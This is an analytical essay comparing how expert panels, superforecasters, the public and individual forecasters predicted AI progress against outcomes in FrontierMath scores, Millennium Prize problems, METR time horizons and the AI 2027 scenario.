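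Todd gives a different result for the end of 2025, 53%, without naming the problem set. That could be eight out of 15 problems on another hard set. The best model also scored 53% on the *medium* problems when researchers introduced the benchmark, though no model could then solve any of the hard ones. The 33% figure is safer to use because its problem set is known and matches the question the panel answered. The forecasts were too low by either figure.

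### Longer tasks

In the round from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast AI time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. At the start of the survey, the best system had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours at 80% success. Panelists estimated this figure for the end of 2026 and the year in which it would reach eight hours.

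| Group (median) | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

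The experts and superforecasters had probably just extended the long-run trend. Cotra notes that time horizons, measured at 50% success, doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would become about 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what both groups forecast. This method was reasonable, but there were already signs that the pace had picked up. Todd forecast 6 hours and said in October that this seemed on track.

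The groups hardly differed on the near-term question, but the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on the longer-term one. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts on every AI benchmark. Either they had learned from how those forecasts turned out, or they were more willing than the experts to trust the clear trend line that METR provided.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

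Todd, who helped found the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote an article in March 2025 arguing that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He joined the panel that August. In October 2026 he compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

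He acknowledges that his own record is mixed. Of five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too low. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast values between the old trend and the new one, and progress continued on the new one. His forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026 may have been too high. The superforecasters had expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and those two passed $100 billion by July.

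Todd's ranking deserves some caution because he chose the questions after seeing the results and had already argued publicly that progress would be fast. Most of his examples are benchmarks and revenue, which almost everyone underestimated. He notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. A comparison with more questions about such effects would show smaller errors and perhaps a different ranking. On the panel's time horizon question, the superforecasters were no further off than the experts.

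One of his examples also looks different once the starting figure is corrected. He writes that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. But the panel's organisers had told everyone that the current level was 2%, a figure from an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues report that a later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6% in November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists had therefore forecast that AI use would double. If the midpoint is right, it grew by about 40%, so they overestimated its growth even though they underestimated its level.

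Official scores from the panel could settle much of this. Murphy and colleagues designed it to compare each group's accuracy as questions reach their deadlines, and to see whether the best short-run forecasters hold different views about the long run. The institute does not appear to have published those scores yet. For now, the ranking is based on one panelist's selection and the few results the institute has highlighted.

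### Why the junior group came closer

AI Digest's respondents forecast most of their benchmarks more accurately than the panel forecast LiveCodeBench Pro. This doesn't show that junior enthusiasts forecast better than professors, because the two groups mostly forecast different tests. Both groups did forecast FrontierMath. The survey's median was almost exact, while most panelists' near-term forecasts were lower than Todd's 32%, which AI had passed by the end of 2025.

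Some of the tests were also harder to forecast than others. Models already had substantial scores on four of the survey's five benchmarks by the time o3 appeared. On the hard programming problems, the best models had solved one in 15. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. By that reasoning, a model that solves one problem in 15 is a little more than two doublings away from solving five in 15. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees a large gap and forecasts 14%.

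Interest in trends may have helped too. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI progress presumably know the recent scores and expect them to keep rising. Their worst benchmark forecast was the one where many of them neglected the trend. A professor may know far more about why a method works but not have looked at a chart of scores that year. But if following the field closely were enough, the panel's computer scientists and industry staff should have forecast faster progress than its economists, and in the first three rounds they did not. This is a weak test because few of those questions concerned benchmark scores.

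Selection is harder to rule out. AI Digest's readers expected fast progress before they saw the questions, and 2025 was a year of fast progress. The same doubt applies to the AI experts who beat the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. In the survey, the people with the shortest timelines did no better than the rest, which suggests that optimism alone didn't produce good scores. But nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so even the group with "long" timelines was optimistic by the panel's standards, and the survey included hardly any sceptics to compare them with.

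The respondents' forecasts were too high on SWE-Bench Verified and public concern, close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. If they had simply raised every number, their errors would have shown a more consistent pattern. It would take a year of slow progress to find out how much of their accuracy was skill, because people who read the evidence well would then lower their forecasts, while people who always expect rapid gains would not.

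## FrontierMath and the great open problems of mathematics

AI Digest's respondents forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, but they were forecasting only one year ahead. Other people forecast scores on the same benchmark for 2027 and 2030, or predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. They included machine learning researchers, economists, superforecasters, members of the public and some of the world's best mathematicians. AI overtook most of their forecasts before the end of 2026.

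### How mathematicians built the test

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark of the same name in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems and kept them unpublished so that the answers could not be in models' training data. Each answer is a large number or a complicated object, such as a matrix, that a computer can check. A guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about one in 20.

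Murphy and colleagues describe three tiers of difficulty. A quarter of the problems are at the level of the Olympiad or a very strong undergraduate, half need graduate training, and a quarter need a specialist. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, these can take experts weeks. Scientific American reports that only a small group of people in the world could write such questions.

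When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI tested six leading models and let them write and run code. None solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the hardest. He thought that in the near term, without a specialist, solving them would take someone like a graduate student in a related field working with an AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had no idea how to solve the ones he saw.

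Epoch AI also asked Tao, Gowers, fellow Fields medallist Richard Borcherds, and the Olympiad coach Evan Chen about the future of mathematical research. All four thought AI could automate it in principle. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so". Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years, but thought full automation might be possible within a decade if someone spent enough money.

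### From 2% to saturation

| Date | Best score, Tiers 1–3 | Best score, Tier 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| November 2024 | under 2% | – |
| April 2025 | 19% | – |
| July 2025 | – | about 5% |
| October 2025 | 29% | 13% |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | – |
| Early 2026 | 50% | 38% |
| September 2026 | 94% | 97.6% |

The April figure is lower than the roughly 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 because it comes from Epoch AI's own tests. GPT-6 Astra got the last Tier 4 score, which OpenAI rounded to 98% in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

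OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of the problems and solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI withholds some of them from OpenAI to check for this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the first three tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had full access to and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

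Public results from October 2025 gave a clue that scores would soon jump. The best single attempt at the first three tiers scored 29%, but Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one model. GPT-5 alone had solved 46% across 32 attempts, compared with about 25% in a single attempt. Models could already solve many of the problems, but not reliably. Making a model more reliable usually takes less time than giving it a new ability, so 57% was probably a better guide to the following year's scores than 29%.

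### The expert panel's forecasts

In mid-2025, when the best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers was 19%, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked participants to forecast the best score at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert predicted 31%, 55% and 75%, and that superforecasters gave similar answers. The public's medians were 27%, 38% and 50%. The panel didn't ask about 2026, but the midpoint between the forecasts for 2025 and 2027 is 43% for experts and about 33% for the public. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

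The median expert gave a 25% chance that the FrontierMath score would be above 93% at the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected scores above 90% by 2030.

Traders on a play-money prediction market came closer than the panel. In an undated snapshot of *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, they considered 2026 the most likely year, at 41%, followed by 2027 at 26%. The snapshot may have been taken before or after the panel made its forecasts, so it can't show that the traders had better judgment.

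### Forecasts about a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Forecasters have often used the other six as a test of whether AI can make major discoveries.

The practitioners AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave the latest date, with a median of about 2054. Todd describes the question as being about an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem.

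In August and September 2025, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on that round, gives medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. Individual experts differed much more. For 2030, a quarter said 10% or less and another quarter said at least 50%. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027.

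Some crowds were more optimistic. On Metaculus, 230 people gave a 38% chance in answer to isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). A play-money market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, stood at 31%. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035.

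In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and gave a timeline of 12 to 18 months. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. In June the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on any of the problems. LEAP reports that panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored him or dismissed such statements as corporate publicity.

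Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success with open problems. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Todd reports no probability from either of them, so their forecasts can only be scored as right or wrong, and Schmidt's was right.

### What AI solved in 2026

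AI made progress on smaller open problems first. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in discrete geometry in May. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials. OpenAI then announced solutions to ten more major problems.

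On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The solution shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the equations break down, if a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents. Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) adds that a model checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that the method grew out of recent work by two human mathematicians. Others dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves, but this hardly affects the panel's forecasts, which required only substantial help from AI.

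On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of progress that needs a new insight.

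| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borcherds | Late 2024 | AI overtakes people at research in about ten years | No agreed test, but AI helped solve two Millennium problems within about two years |
| AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | Problem of Millennium rank solved about 2054 | September 2026, 28 years earlier |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Millennium problem solved within 12 to 18 months | Another company did it after 20 months |
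| Panel experts (median) | Mid-2025 | FrontierMath at 55% by end of 2027, 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel public (median) | Mid-2025 | FrontierMath at 38% by end of 2027, 50% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Clay Institute president | June 2025 | AI very far from a serious contribution | Wrong within 15 months |
| Schmidt | July 2025 | AI succeeds with open problems | Right |
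| Panel experts, superforecasters and public | August–September 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September and November 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | Same event: 7% by end of 2027 | September and November 2026 |

If the 2026 proofs count for the 2027 deadline, the panel's 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and Todd's 7% has a score of 0.86. Some panelists may have given low forecasts because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. That rule can explain a low forecast for 2027, but not why the median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would make no such contribution by 2040.

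### The old rate of discovery

Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving at least one of the remaining problems would be about 9% between September 2025 and the end of 2027, and about 19% by the end of 2030. The panel's median forecasts for AI were 10% and 20%.

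The match may be a coincidence, since panelists gave many different reasons. But it means the median forecast through 2030 allowed for almost no speed-up in mathematics, with AI assisting on problems people would have solved anyway. At the old rate, the chance of two problems being solved within 15 months was about 1 in 800.

### Straight lines and slowdowns

Todd says one of his mistakes was to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. The panel's median forecasts for FrontierMath were below a straight line. The best score rose from 1% for models available in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or about 1.8 points a month. Extending that line gives 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027. The median expert forecast was close to the line for 2025, at 31%, but 22 points below it for 2027, at 55%.

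Panelists with low forecasts said they expected progress to slow. Some argued that the fastest progress was over, or that companies would lose interest in the benchmark. Even one of the more optimistic panelists, who reasoned from the earlier MATH benchmark, thought a score of 70 to 80% was plausible only by 2028.

The usual alternative to a straight line is to extrapolate the odds, meaning the number of solved problems divided by the number of unsolved ones. The odds on FrontierMath grew about 22-fold between June 2024 and April 2025, doubling roughly every 2.2 months. At that pace, AI would have solved 94% of the problems in June 2026, only about three months before it is known to have reached that score. The straight line gives about 50% for September 2026.

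But the odds method also gives 77% for the end of 2025, when the actual score was 41%. The straight line would have been much closer. The starting score of 1% also represents only about three solved problems, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change the curve. Forecasters in 2025 had good reason to consider the faster curve, but not enough to rely on it.

### Known answers and new discoveries

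Todd also wrongly assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. Many panelists made the same argument. One mathematician contrasted Olympiad questions, which a gifted student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, with Millennium problems, which can take up a whole career. By that reasoning, AI's gold-level result at the 2025 Olympiad was weak evidence that it could solve open problems.

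There was a gap between AI's performance on benchmark problems and on open ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the more interesting and difficult open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, scored 3%. This fits an argument the mathematician Daniel Litt made in January 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

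Money seems to have made up for much of the gap. Aaronson puts the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes solution at $15 million or more, at least 50,000 times the budget for one Erdős problem. A forecaster who correctly expected a model to rarely make a discovery in an ordinary test could still have been wrong about the date, because a company needed only one success and could pay for thousands of agents to look for it.

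Some discoveries also needed fewer new ideas than people expected. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of responses to a further batch of OpenAI results in October, Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two completely unrelated problems. He called the solutions deeply creative, but they relied partly on a technique mathematicians had already published. A model trained on most of the literature is well placed to try such techniques where nobody else has.

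### Mathematicians and practitioners

Mathematicians knew how hard these problems were for people, while practitioners knew more about the AI systems. Computer scientists and industry staff on the panel gave about the same probabilities as economists and the public, so knowing the systems made no visible difference there. The practitioners in the AI Impacts survey did worse, with a median of 2054, while the panel's answers imply a 50% chance by about 2037. Part of that gap arose because the panel's question also counted assistance and the panel answered eight months later.

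The mathematicians disagreed. Borcherds's guess of ten years was one of the better long-range ones, though he was answering a broader question. He based it partly on chess, because strong players had once told him that computers would never understand certain things about the game, and the computers kept improving anyway. The Clay Institute's president was badly wrong, and so was a mathematician on the panel who doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. In October 2026, Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered one of OpenAI's new results "complete science fiction". He was recalling an earlier expectation in response to a request for gut reactions, so his remark can't be scored as a forecast, but it suggests that experts in the subject were surprised too.

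The 2024 interviews show a gap in the mathematicians' knowledge of AI methods. Tao pointed out that a specialised area may have only a dozen relevant papers to learn from, and that published proofs leave out the failed attempts that teach students how to change course. Both were real obstacles. But Epoch AI noted that none of the four interviewees mentioned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that work. OpenAI had already used it to train o1, which it had released in preview that September. Practitioners could have explained the method to the mathematicians, who could have pointed out that computer-checkable proofs would suit it.

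Hassabis came closest on the date. DeepMind was already working on Navier–Stokes with mathematicians, so he could combine both kinds of knowledge with information about that project. His statement was public eight months before the panel answered, but panelists had reason to discount it because company leaders benefit from sounding confident. He was also partly lucky, since his 18-month window ended in July 2026 without a published solution and the one that appeared in September came from a competitor.

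## Extending trend lines: METR's time horizons and AI 2027

Models nearly saturated FrontierMath in less than two years, so forecasters had only a short trend to extend. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, and forecasters have relied on them heavily since METR introduced the method in March 2025. Other forecasters have estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need, or written detailed scenarios of the years ahead.

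### How METR measures the trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out a certain type of file from four names takes a person three seconds, while making a financial program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though the researchers had to estimate 21 of the lengths.

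AI models then attempt each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

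The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model's chance of solving a task at its horizon is 50% on average, but it varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks close to that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

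Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. Equal distances on such a scale represent equal multiplications, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

In this formula, h0 is the starting horizon, t is now the time since the start, and d is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a one-hour horizon grows to 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 hours, after a year. With a four-month doubling time, it grows to 2³, or 8 hours. After two years, the two forecasts are about 11 hours and 64 hours.

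### The 2025 forecast and the results

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to the date when AI would have a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. A revised version of the paper gives a central estimate of mid-2029. The researchers also fitted a line to models from 2024 and 2025 alone. That line put the date in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in it because it used only seven models.

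In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about one hour. The table extrapolates from that point using both doubling times. The measurements for 2025 come from a revision by METR (2026), and the February 2026 figure comes from Cotra. The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

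| Model | Date | Measured horizon | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 6.6 hours | 27 hours |

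The seven-month line was too low every time, and by September 2026 it was too low by a factor of six. The line that Kwa and colleagues trusted less was more accurate. The time horizon grew from one hour to 40 in 19 months, doubling about every 3.6 months, which is the same rate Faisal gives for METR's latest results. If that continued, AI would reach a one-month horizon around April 2027, two years before the central estimate.

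The individual measurements are rough, but even the low end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the 3.3 hours that the slower line predicts. METR was also running out of long tasks. By January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. The 40-hour figure therefore comes from a different set of tasks than the earlier figures, and some of the increase may be due to the change in tasks.

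Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that time horizons will remain meaningful for much longer tasks. One person has to hold a whole one-hour debugging job in mind, but a team can usually divide a month-long project into parts. If AI agents can divide projects just as well, a system that reliably does two-week tasks might handle projects of any size. She expects this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

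### Why percentage scores need a transformation

Percentage scores can't keep doubling the way time horizons can, so forecasters sometimes extend the trend in the odds, p / (1 − p) for a score p, as one could have done for FrontierMath. Going from 2% to 4% about doubles the odds, from 0.020 to 0.042, while the same two-point gain from 10% to 12% raises them by only 23%. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 0.11 to 0.25.

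METR's success curve gives a reason to expect a model's odds of success to grow at a steady rate. The curve can be rearranged to give odds of (h/t)^β, where h is the model's 50% time horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. If β is 1, the odds on a task double whenever the horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%, which implies that β is between about 0.8 and 1.

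Suppose a benchmark consists entirely of eight-hour tasks, β is 1, and the best model has a one-hour horizon. The model scores 11%. With each doubling of its horizon, its score rises, first to 20%, then to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The gains in percentage points grow until the score is near 50% and then shrink, although the model improves at the same rate throughout. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the first two scores will guess too low at first and too high at the end.

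Odds are unreliable when scores are near zero, as FrontierMath's earliest scores were, and when they are near the top, where faulty problems may keep any model from reaching 100%. Such problems may be one reason scores on SWE-bench Verified stalled at around 81% in 2025.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra made her best-known forecast in her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, written at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She took her reference points, or anchors, from biology instead of a benchmark. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (some 30 years) to learn an adult's skills, training might take 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, was her estimate of the computation performed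 by all the brains in evolutionary history. Most of her other anchors were estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

She weighted the anchors and projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make enough computation affordable. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research would be easier to build and might be enough to lead to the remaining advances.

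Nobody can score either date yet, but there is evidence against the lowest anchor, which is based on a human lifetime. By 2024 the largest training run used around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, fifty times that anchor's estimate, and the resulting model was not transformative. This is little evidence for or against the other anchors.

The dates from such a model depend heavily on its inputs. Epoch AI built a similar one, called the Direct Approach, which replaces the biological anchors with measurements of how language models improve with size. Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's inputs gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI, defined here as the world economy growing by more than 15% in one year. Inputs from the experts in the 2022 tournament gave 2052, and those from the superforecasters gave 2065. The largest cause of the gap was disagreement about how fast spending on training would grow.

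The superforecasters didn't believe the model's output either. Their inputs implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they said about 4%. They may have seen obstacles the model leaves out, or never worked out what their inputs implied.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years that he wrote over a weekend. Kokotajlo had studied philosophy and didn't build AI systems, so he counts as an outsider. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later.

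*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) sorts the claims in Kokotajlo's scenario by subject and finds that most of the technical ones came true. Kokotajlo wrote that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. He expected AI revenue to cover the cost of $100 million training runs by 2023. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024.

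Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions were much less accurate. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that shifted people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, including one for Christians. He has since said that he was probably wrong about persuasion, and that propaganda grew less than he had feared.

The technical half of the scenario was impressive for an outsider, especially compared with the professional forecasters who underestimated MATH scores that same summer. But he gave no probabilities, and a grader has to decide what counts as a "bureaucracy" of AI agents. People also remember this scenario because its predictions turned out well, and may have forgotten others from 2021 that failed.

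### AI 2027 and its pace

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, he and his co-authors there, including the superforecaster Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all of a leading company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's first few months against what happened. The table adds a later revenue figure from Todd and a prediction about China that Nardo checked.

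| Prediction | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| China centralises its AI laboratories | by mid-2026 | had not happened by December 2026 |

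Lifland and Kokotajlo converted AI 2027's measurable predictions into a pace, where 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90%. The scenario covers 32 months, from April 2025 to December 2027. At a constant 90% of its pace, its last events would happen around March 2028, and at 70%, around January 2029.

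The estimated pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. The February figure weights each category of prediction equally, while a plain average of all the predictions gave 75%. The forecasters were also grading themselves, though they reported an embarrassing error in a graph they had published. Time horizons had grown at only 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario.

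*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought was the single most likely, not their median forecast. In February 2026, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s. He therefore expected a pace below 100% of the scenario's, and 70 to 90% is closer than most forecasters came in the same period.

Nardo argues that politics is harder to forecast because there is no graph to extend. The scenario's revenue forecasts partly support this. Revenue is an economic measure, not a technical one, but it has grown steadily, and the forecasts were close for 2025 and too low for 2026. There is no similar data series for predicting whether a government will merge its country's AI companies.

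### The November 2026 update

By August, Lifland and colleagues were looking for alternatives to time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They also extrapolated uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and thought it would have to reach 20. The extra speed (uplift minus one) would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. He estimated that each doubling would take five months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested 3.6 months, which would give late 2027.

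Three months later the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

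Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and guessed that AI's work accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. The extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The group's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

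This is thin evidence for such a large change. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the 1.9 could be from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test problems are. METR called the 80% a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the speed-up. If METR is right, though, AI may progress faster than the scenario predicted, even though it progressed more slowly in 2025.

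### The case against extending trends

One objection is that the growth rate depends on where the trend starts. METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days for models since 2023 (7-fold) and 89 days for models since 2024 (17-fold). The rate also depends on the tasks, since METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

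Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was a compromise between these rates. The long-run rate implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she went higher in case the faster growth continued. The 89-day rate, which METR published two weeks after her forecast, would have given more than 110 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours. A sceptic can fairly say that the data alone didn't determine which forecast to make, so she had to use judgment.

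The time-horizon scale may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration. It can't explain the growth from one hour to 40 hours, because difficulty rises steadily with task length in that range.

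Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so nobody can say whether AI is "really" improving exponentially. That is a good reason not to read too much into a curve's shape, but a forecaster can still use the curve to predict the next measurement.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress because few people extend the trend line of a test on which every model has scored zero for years. METR's original tasks also had answers that a computer could check, and companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

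Kwa and colleagues had tried to address this worry by rating their longer tasks for messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. This is reassuring about the trend, though even the messy tasks were scored automatically.

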